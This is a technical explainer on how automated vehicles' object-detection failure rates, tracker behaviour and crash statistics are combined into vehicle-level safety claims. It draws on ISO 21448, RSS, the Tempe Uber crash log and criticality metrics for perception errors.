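# From perception errors to crash risk: how detection failure rates are turned into vehicle-level safety claims for automated driving

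## The claim to be proved and the steps between a frame and a crash

An automated vehicle detects other road users with a neural network. Engineers train the network on many thousands of labelled sensor recordings, then test it on recordings they held back. The result, such as "90 percent of objects found", describes how well the network does on single snapshots of the road. Regulators and the public instead need to know how often the vehicle will hit something or hurt someone over millions of kilometres of ordinary use. A statement about the crash or injury rate of the whole vehicle is called a vehicle-level claim.

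The vehicle-level figure does not follow directly from the snapshot figure. A network can miss a parked car in one snapshot and find it a tenth of a second later, with no effect on the drive. It can also miss one pedestrian for three seconds and cause a death while its average score stays excellent. Deriving the vehicle-level figure from the snapshot figure takes an argument with several steps, each with its own assumption.

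### From the sensors to the brakes

Most automated vehicles work in a fixed order, which *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) summarizes as perceive, plan, act. Perception starts with the sensors, usually cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. A frame is one sensor snapshot together with what the software reports for it. The detector is the learned component that reports the objects in a single frame. A tracker links detections over time into objects with a position, speed and history. The result is essentially a list of the road users around the vehicle, which *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) calls a world model. The planner uses that list to choose a path and speed, and the steering, motor and brakes carry them out.

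Engineers have more settled ways of assuring some of these stages than others. For steering and brakes, they use duplicate hardware and methods that certifiers already know. For planning, Oboril and colleagues rely on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a formal model of safe driving that includes the distance a car must keep from the one in front. RSS protects against a bad plan only if the world model is right. So they make a reasonable simplification, leaving planning errors out of their calculation and treating perception as the main source of crashes.

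Perception can go wrong about whether an object exists, about its state (position or speed), or about its class, as when a pedestrian comes out as a cyclist. Errors of existence matter most here. A miss, or false negative, is a real object that the detector does not report in a frame. A false alarm, or false positive, is a reported object that is not there. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds:

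recall = objects found / (objects found + objects missed)

A detector with 90 percent recall misses one object in ten in the average frame. Recall doesn't measure false alarms, so a detector that reported objects everywhere would score perfectly. Testers therefore count false alarms as well.

A miss can leave the vehicle driving at speed towards a car it has not detected. A false alarm can make it brake hard for nothing with traffic close behind. Errors in estimated distance or speed can have similar effects. If the software places a car farther away than it is, for example, the vehicle may brake too late, as it might after a miss. Many other errors are harmless, such as a ghost object two lanes from the vehicle's path that does not change how it drives. An error is safety-relevant if it changes the vehicle's behaviour in a way that affects safety, and ordinary recall does not distinguish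 these errors from the rest.

### Safety cases and the vocabulary of ISO 21448

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For an automated vehicle, that use is driving within its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it is designed for. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, lists claims that a safety case should contain. One is that perception performs acceptably, and Hoss and colleagues report that manufacturers must support this claim with at least the false negative and false positive rates. The standard does not prescribe how to run the tests, and the manufacturer has to supply the reasoning that connects these rates to crashes.

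The international standard ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a flipped bit in memory. But a detector that runs exactly as built and overlooks a pedestrian in low sun has not malfunctioned. More fundamentally, Hoss and colleagues point out that ISO 26262 relies on the assumption that engineers can specify everything a component should do, while learned perception has no full specification beyond its training data. A second standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise without a malfunction, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". Under this standard, manufacturers search for triggering conditions, which are circumstances, such as glare or an unusual vehicle, that expose a weakness in the system.

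The quantitative argument uses three terms. Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures are in place. The acceptance criterion is the highest rate of harm that the manufacturer may treat as tolerable. The validation target is the test result, such as a number of failure-free kilometres, that counts as showing that the vehicle meets the criterion.

*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) traces these terms through the standard's own example, an automatic emergency brake. The hazard is that the system brakes for an object that isn't there and the car behind runs into the braking car. The analyst divides the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions that year to get the average distance human drivers cover between such collisions. The acceptance criterion is that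 the emergency brake must not fire without cause more than once per that distance, on average, and the analyst can tighten it with a safety factor. The validation target is the distance test cars must cover to show that the system meets this criterion. It is longer than the criterion's distance because a short run without failures may be luck.

The example also shows how much judgement goes into choosing a criterion. Betschinske and colleagues call the choice conservative in one respect, since many needless brakings end without a collision. It is also lenient, because an emergency brake cannot prevent every rear-end collision, so a system that caused as many of these collisions as humans do would do more harm than good.

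ISO 21448 names several grounds on which a manufacturer may base a criterion:

- Positive risk balance: the system must prevent more harm than it causes.
- ALARP ("as low as reasonably possible"): developers must go on reducing the risk until further measures are no longer reasonable.
- MEM ("minimal endogenous mortality"): the system may add only a small amount to the lowest natural death rate found in any age group.
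- GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good"): the new system must be, taken as a whole, no worse than comparable systems already in use.

Each ground needs different data. ALARP requires studies of what else is feasible, MEM mortality statistics, and GAMAB the record of an established system, which driverless cars have only begun to build up. The German government's ethics commission on automated driving chose positive risk balance, which uses the human accident rate as the benchmark. It held that authorities may approve such systems only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers.

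### Units of failure

Detector developers, safety engineers and road statisticians all speak of failure rates, and they count different things.

| Rate | What one count is | What the rate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Per frame | One object missing from one snapshot | Whether the next frames repeat the miss |
| Per object | One object missed, for however many frames | Whether the object was in the vehicle's way |
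| Per encounter | One approach to an object in which perception failed to register it in time | How many encounters an hour of driving brings |
| Per hour | One failure or crash, over driving time | How fast the vehicle was going |
| Per kilometre | One failure, crash or death, over distance | What kind of road it was |
| Per injury | One person hurt or killed, graded by severity | Crashes and near misses that hurt nobody |

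An encounter is one approach of the vehicle to one object, and it normally lasts many frames. At 10 frames a second, an hour of driving holds 36,000 frames. An error rate of one in 100,000 means one error every 2.8 hours if it is measured per frame, but one every 100,000 hours if it is measured per hour.

Oboril and colleagues state in their introduction that a perception error rate below 10⁻⁵ is necessary for a mean time between collisions of a million hours. They give no unit for the error rate there, and only a later table makes clear that they mean errors per hour. They also test a lidar detector on 1.4 hours of recordings (25,200 frames) and find three severe misses lasting 17 frames in all. They report the resulting rate as 12.1 errors per second, but 17 missed frames in 5,040 seconds is 12.1 per hour. Counting the three missed objects instead of the 17 missed frames gives about 2.1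 per hour from the same recordings.

Detector scores and crash rates also differ in scope. Betschinske and colleagues and Hoss and colleagues both distinguish microscopic measures, which concern a single scene, from macroscopic ones, which average over a fleet and everything it meets. A crash rate is macroscopic. A detector's average score over a test set is macroscopic only if the test set contains road situations in the proportions in which a fleet would meet them.

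### How often human drivers crash

Oboril and colleagues base their target for severe accidents on German motorways in 2019, where there were 19,980 accidents in 252.8 billion kilometres of driving. At an average of 100 km/h, that is one accident in about 130,000 hours. They want automated vehicles to do 10 to 100 times better, which means roughly one severe collision in one million to ten million hours.

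The count of 19,980 is probably mislabelled, though. Oboril and colleagues describe it as accidents with severe or fatal injuries, but other figures suggest that it covers every accident in which anyone was hurt. *Motorway*, a page by the German insurers' accident research group UDV, gives 17,755 motorway accidents with personal injury of any degree in 2022, on about 230 billion kilometres a year. That is again one accident per 130,000 hours. IamExpat's *Number of road traffic deaths in Germany reaches 60-year low* reports that 6.7 percent of Germany's injury accidents in 2019 happened on motorways. If 19,980 is that 6.7 percent, the country had about 298,000 injury accidents, which fits the 384,000 people injured that year.

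Severe accidents must then be rarer than the benchmark implies. IamExpat's article places 11.7 percent of the year's road deaths on motorways, about 356 people. The European Transport Safety Council's *Ranking EU Progress on Road Safety* (2026) counts 18.1 seriously injured people for every death on German roads, where "serious" means at least 24 hours in hospital. Together, these figures give a crude estimate of one seriously injured person in about 400,000 hours of motorway driving. The true interval is likely longer, because motorway accidents kill more people per injury than accidents elsewhere. By this estimate, human drivers on motorways are at least three times harder to beat than the usual figure suggests.

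*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) uses the 3,046 deaths on German roads in 2019, a rate of 4.0 per billion kilometres, or one per 250 million kilometres. At 100 km/h, that is one death per 2.5 million hours of driving, or 90 billion frames at 10 frames a second. The paper gives a motorway rate of 1.1 deaths per billion kilometres, though 356 deaths over 252.8 billion kilometres would make it 1.4. With either rate, the human benchmark for a vehicle that drives only on motorways is about three times stricter than the national average.

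The German figures have since changed slightly. The International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Annual Report 2025* records 2,770 deaths in 2024, and ETSC's *Germany* gives 2,814 for 2025, or about 3.7 per billion kilometres if Germans drove as far that year as in 2019. The American rate is higher. *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, a release by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimates 36,640 deaths for that year, or 1.10 per 100 million miles (6.8 per billion kilometres). NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.02 per 100 million miles (6.3 per billion kilometres). Among the 22 countries for which ITF has distance data, the rate per billion kilometres ranges from 1.9 in Norway to 7.8 in Czechia and the United States (the American figure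 is for 2023). A vehicle could therefore have a death rate well below the American average and still have twice the Norwegian average.

Turning any of these rates into an acceptance criterion for perception requires further assumptions. Gottschalk and colleagues suppose that the public will want machines to fail 10 to 100 times less often than people, and that perception may account for only a tenth to a half of the total allowed risk, since other parts of the vehicle fail too. Perception could then cause at most one death in 5 billion kilometres at the lenient end and one in 250 billion at the strict end, which is about a third of the distance all vehicles in Germany drive in a year. Gottschalk and colleagues call these factors ad hoc and ask for public debate about them. The fifty-fold range depends on ethical and political choices, so testing detectors will not narrow it.

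### Six premises

Crash records of driverless fleets measure harm directly, but only once the vehicles are on the road. A safety case that starts from detector tests has to calculate its way there. In outline:

harm per hour = encounters per hour × share of encounters with a miss long enough to matter × share of those misses that lead to a crash × average harm per crash

The calculation is sound only if six premises hold.

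1. **The test frames represent real driving.** The recordings must contain the ODD's roads, weather, light and road users in realistic proportions. Oboril and colleagues wanted a motorway result and found no public motorway data set large enough for testing a detector, so they used recordings published by the ride-hailing company Lyft instead.

2. **Frame misses combine into object misses in a known way.** If each frame were a fresh draw, a long run of misses would be extremely unlikely. A persistent miss repeats because its cause, such as the object's appearance, does not change from frame to frame, and then ten misses in a row may be hardly rarer than one.

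3. **Object misses meet dangerous situations at a known rate.** This rate is the exposure: how often the vehicle is in a situation where the error could lead to a crash. Data on human traffic supply an estimate, but an automated vehicle may keep other distances and speeds than people do. Heavy rain might also make misses and dangerous situations more frequent at the same time.

4. **The harm that follows is known.** The same miss can cost a bumper at 20 km/h and a life at 100. Injury statistics help less than one would hope, because, as ETSC warns, police records miss many injuries, and the slighter the injury, the more often it goes unrecorded.

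5. **The sample is large enough.** Three severe misses in 1.4 hours of recordings are enough to show that a detector falls far short of a human driver. To show that one surpasses a human driver, testers need evidence about events that occur once in hundreds of thousands of hours or less.

6. **Nothing important lies outside the list of known failures.** ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to show that the residual risk from unknown hazardous scenarios also meets the acceptance criterion. A rate measured on known kinds of failure covers the unknown ones only if they are few or mild, and the measured rate itself is no evidence of that.

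## From missed frames to missed objects: tracking and smoothing over time

A tracker removes nearly all of the detector's misses that are independent of one another before they reach the planner, but almost none of the persistent ones. The calculated rate of missed objects can therefore differ by a factor of billions between these two cases, even when the detector's score is the same.

### How a tracker starts, keeps and drops an object

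Most vehicle trackers use an approach called tracking by detection, in which the detector processes each frame by itself and the tracker links the results. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *MCTrack*, describe a tracker of this kind that ranked first on two of the main driving benchmarks, KITTI and nuScenes. With every new frame, a typical tracker goes through these steps:

1. It predicts where each known object should be by now, usually with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating motion from noisy measurements. MCTrack's filter assumes that an object keeps its current acceleration.
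2. It matches the new detections to the predictions by the overlap of their boxes and the distance between their centres. MCTrack does this first on a map seen from above. It then tries the leftovers again in the camera image, because a camera's estimate of distance can be wrong by 10 metres.
3. For each match, it corrects the object's position and speed, using both the prediction and the measurement.
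4. A detection that matches nothing starts a tentative track, which does not go to the planner yet.
5. The tracker confirms a tentative track once it has enough hits. A common test is an M-of-N rule: the detector must have found the object in at least M of the last N frames.
6. A confirmed object without a match stays on the list at its predicted position. Engineers call this coasting.
7. After a set number of misses in a row, the tracker drops the object. If the detector finds it again later, it starts over as a tentative track.

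Suppose a detector misses a real car in 5 percent of frames and raises a false alarm at a particular spot in 5 percent, and that frames are independent. With the same detector, a tracker that requires three detections in five frames fails to confirm the car in its first five frames about once in 860 cases, and confirms the false alarm in five frames equally rarely.

### What smoothing costs

That gain comes with a delay, because a 3-of-5 rule cannot confirm an object before the third frame, which at 10 frames a second is 0.2 seconds after the first detection. A car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres in that time, and the delay is longer if the detector misses the object in one of the early frames. Some objects are never confirmed. *A Geometry-Informed Computer Vision Method for Detecting and Examining Overtaking Vehicles* (2026) tested a bicycle-mounted camera that confirmed overtaking vehicles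 from their tracks. It confirmed 308 of 315 and reported no false ones. Of the seven it missed, four were hidden behind another vehicle for too long to build up enough track history. The detector found the other three too rarely or too late.

Coasting can create ghost tracks, which are boxes that stay on the list after their objects have moved or gone, and a vehicle may brake for one. *Albireo* (2026), a system that saves computing power by running its detector on only some frames, keeps a confirmed object through at most two successive misses. When its developers tried allowing five or eight, ghost tracks made it less accurate. Other designers accept more ghost tracks. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) uses a tracker that drops a car only after nine misses in a row, in a scenario where five more misses lead to a crash.

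Dropping an object too early can lead to a crash even after the object is detected again. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) simulated motorway driving in which the car ahead vanished from perception for more than 0.4 seconds. The automated vehicle crashed in 27.3 percent of runs, after the lead car had reappeared. The controller treated the lead car as newly detected and started braking 0.6 seconds late on average.

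A new track also has no reliable speed. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) initially assigns each new object the sensing vehicle's own speed. This is sensible on a racetrack, where rivals drive about equally fast, but for a broken-down car on a motorway it would be dangerously wrong until enough detections had corrected it. Established tracks can lag too. *A2RL Vmax* (2026) ran a standard Kalman-filter tracker on racing data and found that it performed surprisingly well on straights, but tracks broke up when the car carrying the sensors turned quickly. The usual tracking scores would reveal little of this lag because, as Wang and colleagues complain, they measure whether a track stays connected, not whether its speed and acceleration are right.

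### Two detectors with the same score

Two detectors run at 10 frames a second, and each misses 5 percent of objects in the average frame. How often will each one miss the same object for ten frames in a row, or a full second?

In the first detector, the misses are independent. The probability of ten in a row is

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴, or about 1 in 10 trillion.

The second detector never finds 1 object in 1,000, perhaps because nothing like it was in the training data. It misses the other 999 independently in 4.9 percent of frames, which brings its overall rate to the same 5 percent. The probability of ten misses in a row is now

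0.001 + 0.999 × 0.049¹⁰ ≈ 0.001, or about 1 in 1,000.

Both detectors have a recall of 95 percent. Recall counts misses regardless of their order or which objects were missed, so a frame-level test gives the same result for both detectors no matter how many frames it includes.

The two detectors would behave very differently on the road. Suppose the vehicle always has one object in view and meets 100 different ones an hour. The first detector would then miss an object ten times running about once in 300 million hours, well beyond the one to ten million hours that Oboril and colleagues want between severe collisions. The second would miss an object completely every ten hours. Most of those objects would be out of the vehicle's way, but no tracker setting would help with the rest, because a track has to start with a detection and the second detector never detects them.

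Counting missed objects instead of missed frames would distinguish the two detectors, but only with a large enough sample. A test set of 1,000 objects has a 37 percent chance of containing none that the second detector cannot find.

Real detectors probably mix these patterns with a milder kind of persistence, where one miss makes the next more likely but not certain. The simplest model of this is a Markov chain in which the chance of a miss depends only on whether the previous frame was a miss. Every row below has an overall miss rate of 5 percent.

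| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average run of misses | Chance of missing ten given frames in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (independent) | 1.05 frames | 1 in 10 trillion |
| 20% | 1.25 frames | 1 in 39 million |
| 50% | 2 frames | 1 in 10,000 |
| 80% | 5 frames | 1 in 150 |

If misses come in runs that average only two frames, a ten-frame gap is a billion times more likely than if misses were independent. Coasting longer still helps in this model, because with a 50 percent chance that a miss repeats in the next frame, a 20-frame gap occurs only about once in 10 million. For the detector that never finds some objects, the chance of a gap is 1 in 1,000 whether the gap lasts 20 frames or 200.

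In the car-following simulations in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the length of the gaps between detections affected collisions much more than the share of frames with a detection did. Collisions became rarer as that share rose to about 75 percent, but further increases made no difference. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, list timing among the things that standard perception scores leave out. They write that long gaps may be of "slightly higher" concern than sporadic ones, but the simulation and the arithmetic both suggest that the difference is larger.

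### Why misses persist

*Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gave an early explanation of why detectors often miss the same object in consecutive frames. A trained detector gives similar outputs for similar inputs, and two frames of the same car a tenth of a second apart are very similar. Whatever made the detector miss the car in one frame, such as its distance, its colour or something standing in front of it, is usually still there in the next. Trackers of the time nevertheless modelled each miss as an independent event.

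Motro and Ghosh addressed this by giving each tracked object one more property, which they called detectability. The detector finds a detectable object with the usual probability and never finds an undetectable one. The tracker cannot observe this property directly, so it keeps a probability that the object is detectable. A detection sets that probability to one, and a miss lowers it. Between frames, the object can switch between the two states, as in a Markov chain.

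A dark, distant car from KITTI, a public set of driving recordings, illustrates the effect. The detector finds the car, loses it for three frames and then finds it again. Before the gap, the tracker gives a probability of 0.999 that the car exists. If misses are independent and occur in 5 percent of frames, three misses reduce that probability to 0.11, and the tracker will probably drop a car that is still on the road. If the tracker also accounts for detectability, the probability falls only to 0.875.

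The results differ because the two models assign different probabilities to three misses in a row. If misses are independent, the probability of missing a real car three times is 0.05³, or 0.000125. That is smaller than the original 0.001 chance that there was no car, so "no car" becomes the more likely explanation. Motro and Ghosh's persistent version assumes that objects are detectable 95 percent of the time and that the influence of the previous state halves with each frame. If the detector always finds a detectable car, the first miss has a probability of only 0.025, but the next two have a probability of 0.525 each. The product is 0.0069, well above 0.001, so the more likely explanation is a real car that is temporarily undetectable. This simplified calculation gives a 0.87 probability that the car is real, close to the published value.

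False alarms also persist from frame to frame, so a tracker that treats them as independent becomes too confident. In another KITTI scene, the detector repeatedly reported a vehicle where there was only a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles. It gave each report only about a 15 percent chance of being real, but after four such reports, a tracker that assumes independence can reach a probability of 0.998 that the vehicle exists. An M-of-N rule would confirm this false vehicle as readily as a real one. Motro and Ghosh therefore also let their tracker follow suspected false objects, which it assumes rarely move and tend to vanish when the viewing angle changes.

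They tested both changes on ten KITTI scenes with 281 vehicles, using a score called MOTA, which subtracts misses, false alarms and confused identities from a perfect 100. Tracking false objects raised the score by 5.2 points with a strong lidar detector, 14.1 with a simpler one and 13.1 with a camera and sparse lidar combined. Detectability added only 0.2, 1.3 and 0.8 points, respectively.

Persistent misses could still matter despite those small gains. Motro and Ghosh say the strong detector gained little because their tracker already accounted for hidden objects and could safely use low-confidence detections, so few unexpected misses remained. The score is probably another reason, since MOTA is also a total over frames, and a car lost for three frames barely changes it. The sample was also small, so it could easily have missed rare failures. If a detector never found 1 vehicle in 1,000,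 a set of 281 would contain no such vehicle about three times in four. Detectability can only help a tracker keep an object that the detector has already found. Motro and Ghosh say that a tracker cannot repair misses and can only handle objects sensibly while the misses last.

Hardware faults can also cause persistent errors. Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware faults that matter*, simulated single memory bits stuck at one value while detectors processed a driving sequence of 126 images. In the worst cases, the detector kept missing up to 64 percent of the objects it would otherwise have found, and persistent false detections covered up to 83 percent of the image. ISO 26262 covers such faults as malfunctions, but they violate the same independence assumption.

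### How long misses last in practice

*A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection* (Mao, Yang and Dally, 2019) measures how many frames pass between an object's appearance and its first detection. If a detector has the same chance of finding every object in every frame, the share of objects still undetected falls by a constant factor per frame. The paper fits a curve of this form to the delays of three detectors on 666 objects in everyday video. The fitted curves predict that 5.3, 0.4 and 10.2 percent of objects would remain undetected after 100 frames, but the measured shares were 10.2, 3.6 and 14.3 percent.

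The constant-chance model was wrong by a factor of about nine for the best of the three detectors. The test also favored the model, because Mao and colleagues fitted each curve to the detector's average delay, which the hardest objects had pushed up. The longest delays they examined came from objects that were very low in resolution, heavily occluded or half out of the picture. The videos included birds and dogs as well as cars, so the percentages do not apply to driving, but the shape of the delay distribution's tail probably does.

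They also showed that detection delay has little effect on average precision, a standard frame-level score that combines recall with the share of reports that are correct. When they deleted the first five detections of every object, average precision only fell from 0.64 to 0.63, while their delay measure rose from 9.0 to 13.8 frames. Choosing a detector by average precision can even favor the slower one. Smoothing inside the detector, by combining features from several frames, raised average precision from 0.642 to 0.675 but lengthened the delay from 9.0 to 10.2 frames, because the detector's confidence in a new object built up slowly.

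Older detectors missed a large share of objects completely. *Tracking the Trackers* (2017) found that 18 percent of pedestrian trajectories in a public tracking benchmark had no detection in any frame. When the researchers discarded the least confident 10 percent of detections, that share rose to 55 percent. The number of objects a detector never finds therefore depends on the confidence threshold as well as the network, and a threshold that removes false detections can also leave real pedestrians undetected for their whole time in view.

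Performance has improved greatly since then, but the remaining misses still cluster. *Once Detected, Never Lost* (2023) describes an offline lidar system that can follow objects backwards as well as forwards in time. It completely missed only about 5,100 of 1.03 million vehicle boxes, or half a percent. The missed boxes belonged mostly to vehicles with very few lidar points and to vehicles in view only briefly. A system in a moving car cannot use future frames, so it should do worse. A vehicle in view only briefly also leaves the tracker little time to recover, so these misses deserve close attention in a driving test even though they are few.

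Some recent papers directly measure how long misses or correct tracking last. *Following the Flow* (2026), on detecting small objects with event cameras, reports the longest run of misses as a share of the time an object is present, so an object that is never detected gets the worst possible value. *Model Optimization for Multi-Camera 3D Detection and Tracking* (2026) reports the average duration of unbroken, correct tracking in seconds. This is easy to interpret, but the average excludes the worst failures, objects that are never detected, because they have no tracks.

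Testers also have to decide whether a short gap counts as a failure. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (2023) notes that they may ignore one missed frame in the middle of a track if they can prove that it is irrelevant to the driving task. That seems reasonable for such a short gap, provided the tester reports long gaps separately.

### Predicting misses from the detector's activations

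If the causes of a miss build up over several frames, a monitor might be able to detect them inside the detector's network. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026) tested this idea in *TRIM*. TRIM leaves the detector unchanged and reads its activations, the values it computes between input and output. It reduces each channel of activations to five statistics, such as the mean and the maximum, and passes the statistics from four successive frames to a small second network. That network estimates whether the detector is currently missing at least one road user in a corridor 50 metres long and 11 metres wide ahead of the vehicle.

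Yatbaz and colleagues tested a monitor for missed objects with the lidar detector CenterPoint on 6,019 test frames from nuScenes, 918 of which contained a miss. They measured how often the monitor ranks a random frame with a miss above a random frame without one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor that used single frames scored 0.686, and one that used four frames scored 0.704. The detector's confidence did worse than chance, at 0.436, probably because frames with misses tend to contain more objects, so the detector is usually confident about at least one of them.

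The improvement is consistent, but the monitor remains weak. When set to catch 95 percent of the frames with a miss, it raised false alarms on 75.9 percent of the frames without one, compared with 81.8 percent for the single-frame version. About 18 percent of its roughly 4,700 alarms on this test set would be correct, only slightly more than the 15 percent expected from flagging frames at random. When set to catch 99 percent, every version raised false alarms on more than 90 percent of the frames without a miss. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore propose TRIM, which takes little compute, as one signal among several rather than as a safety mechanism on its own.

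Its forecasts are more relevant to whether misses persist. A slightly weaker version scored 0.692 for the current frame, 0.697 for half a second ahead and 0.687 for 1.5 seconds ahead. Yatbaz and colleagues acknowledge that the scores may be similar partly because the same object stays missed throughout. Their labels record only that a frame contains a miss, not which object was missed, so the experiment cannot separate warnings of new misses from the continuation of old ones.

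### The Tempe crash

A tracker can lose an object's history even when the sensors keep detecting the object. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published the system's log for the seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h).

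| Seconds before impact | Class reported | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
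| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal that depended on its class. For example, the goal for a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was to follow that lane. An object in the class "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. The woman was walking steadily across the road, and a second or so of stored positions would have shown her sideways movement. But her class kept changing, so the software predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the next lane, outside the car's path in both cases.

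The system recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Given its limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly braking force could build up, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from that speed, or a little over two seconds of travel. A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact would have been just enough. The software was also designed to hold back braking for one second after recognizing an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. After that second, it planned only a gradual slowdown because full braking could no longer prevent the collision.

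The operator was supposed to be the safeguard, but looked down towards the centre console for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The Bus and Motorcoach News article *plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes the NTSB's finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its class changes. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software. Uber reported that this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The version also contained other changes, so the replay does not show how much keeping the earlier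 positions contributed.

A per-frame score would have shown very little of this. At 10 frames a second, there are 52 frames between the first lidar detection and the impact, and the published log shows no gap in detection. A tester who counted any detection at the woman's position would get 52 hits, a recall of 100 percent. If the tester also required the class "pedestrian", there would be no hits, because the system never used that class for her. If the tester had labelled her as a bicycle and required that class, there would be about 23 hits, or 44 percent. All three scores would have been the same if the software had kept her earlier positions. Even 52 misses would be only 0.2 percent of the frames in that 39-minute drive.

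## From missed objects to crashes and injuries: relevance, exposure and severity

Whether a missed object leads to a crash depends on where it is, how fast the vehicle is closing on it and whether anyone can still react. The harm then depends mostly on speed. Researchers have put numbers on each step, but they usually assume one of the most important, the chance that a missed hazard ends in a crash.

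### Which errors matter

Oboril and colleagues give a precise test for safety-relevant errors: the error must change the planner's safety decision, so that the vehicle makes an emergency manoeuvre it did not need or omits one it did need. For one vehicle following another, they express the second case as a comparison of three distances:

perceived distance > required safe distance > real distance

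RSS gives the required distance. If the detector misses the vehicle ahead completely, the perceived distance counts as infinite, so the miss is safety-relevant whenever the real distance is shorter than RSS requires.

A severe error is a safety-relevant error that can cause a collision rated S2 or S3 on the ISO 26262 severity scale, which runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (up to fatal). Oboril and colleagues set the threshold at a speed difference of 30 km/h at impact.

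A very short delay in detection can carry a vehicle across that line. A car travelling at 130 km/h that brakes at 8 m/s² after a reaction time of half a second needs 100 metres to stop. If the detector finds a stationary vehicle at 95 metres, the car hits it at 31 km/h. If it finds it at 60 metres, the car hits it at 91 km/h. The car covers the 5 metres between 100 and 95 in 0.14 seconds, or about one and a half frames at 10 frames a second.

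Recall and average precision don't account for relevance, exposure or severity. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) compares a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane with a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. Missing either one lowers recall by the same amount. Most labelled objects in ordinary traffic pose no immediate threat, so a detector's score can rise because it finds more of the distant parked cars, even while it gets worse at finding the few objects in the vehicle's path.

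### Scoring errors by the braking they demand

Planner-centred metrics compare plans instead of detections. A tester runs the planner once on the detector's output and once on the true objects, then measures how far the two planned paths diverge. An error that leaves the plan unchanged does not affect the score. Kaul and colleagues object that the score has no physical meaning for a single error. The score also depends on the planner, so a tester may have to repeat the evaluation whenever the planner changes.

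Criticality metrics use simple physics instead of the planner. The best known is time to collision, the distance to an object divided by the closing speed. It measures urgency well for real objects, but a low value for a phantom object means needless braking rather than an imminent crash. Kaul and colleagues therefore score false alarms and misses separately.

For a false alarm, they calculate how hard the vehicle would have to brake in each frame to avoid the phantom:

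braking = closing speed² / (2 × (distance − closing speed × reaction time))

False speed reduction is the average braking that a false detection would require, multiplied by the duration of the error. In one nuScenes recording, a phantom object stayed 20 to 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at about 8 m/s for 19 seconds (39 frames at two frames a second). The braking required was never more than 1.6 m/s² and sometimes only 0.2, which passengers would hardly notice. Over the 19 seconds, this added up to a false speed reduction of 7.2 m/s (26 km/h), nearly the car's whole speed.

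For each miss, Kaul and colleagues record the hardest braking the vehicle would have needed while the object was undetected. In one recording, a detector missed a car in the vehicle's own lane for about 16 seconds, but the required braking peaked at only 2.4 m/s² because both vehicles were slowing to a stop. They call a miss critical if the required braking is at least 4 m/s², and a false alarm critical if it causes a speed loss of at least 2.5 m/s. Between 65 and 93 percent of errors fell below these thresholds, depending on the detector, data set and type of object.

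The results for cars in nuScenes show where such a score changes the ranking of detectors and where it does not:

| System | Recall | Critical misses | Phantom tracks | Total false speed reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB3DMOT | 0.70 | 696 | 36,239 | 60,242 m/s |
| CenterPoint | 0.67 | 764 | 40,172 | 39,955 m/s |
| BEVFusion | 0.60 | 919 | 3,440 | 4,723 m/s |

For misses, recall and the new score rank the three systems in the same order. For false alarms, the order of AB3DMOT and CenterPoint reverses, because AB3DMOT produces fewer of them but they last longer or demand more braking. On a second data set, Argoverse 2, CenterPoint has the higher total.

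These scores do not estimate crash risk. The highest false speed reduction for a single phantom was 200 m/s (720 km/h), more than any car could lose. The calculation reaches that value because it applies the maximum braking of 10 m/s² for 20 seconds without letting the car slow down.

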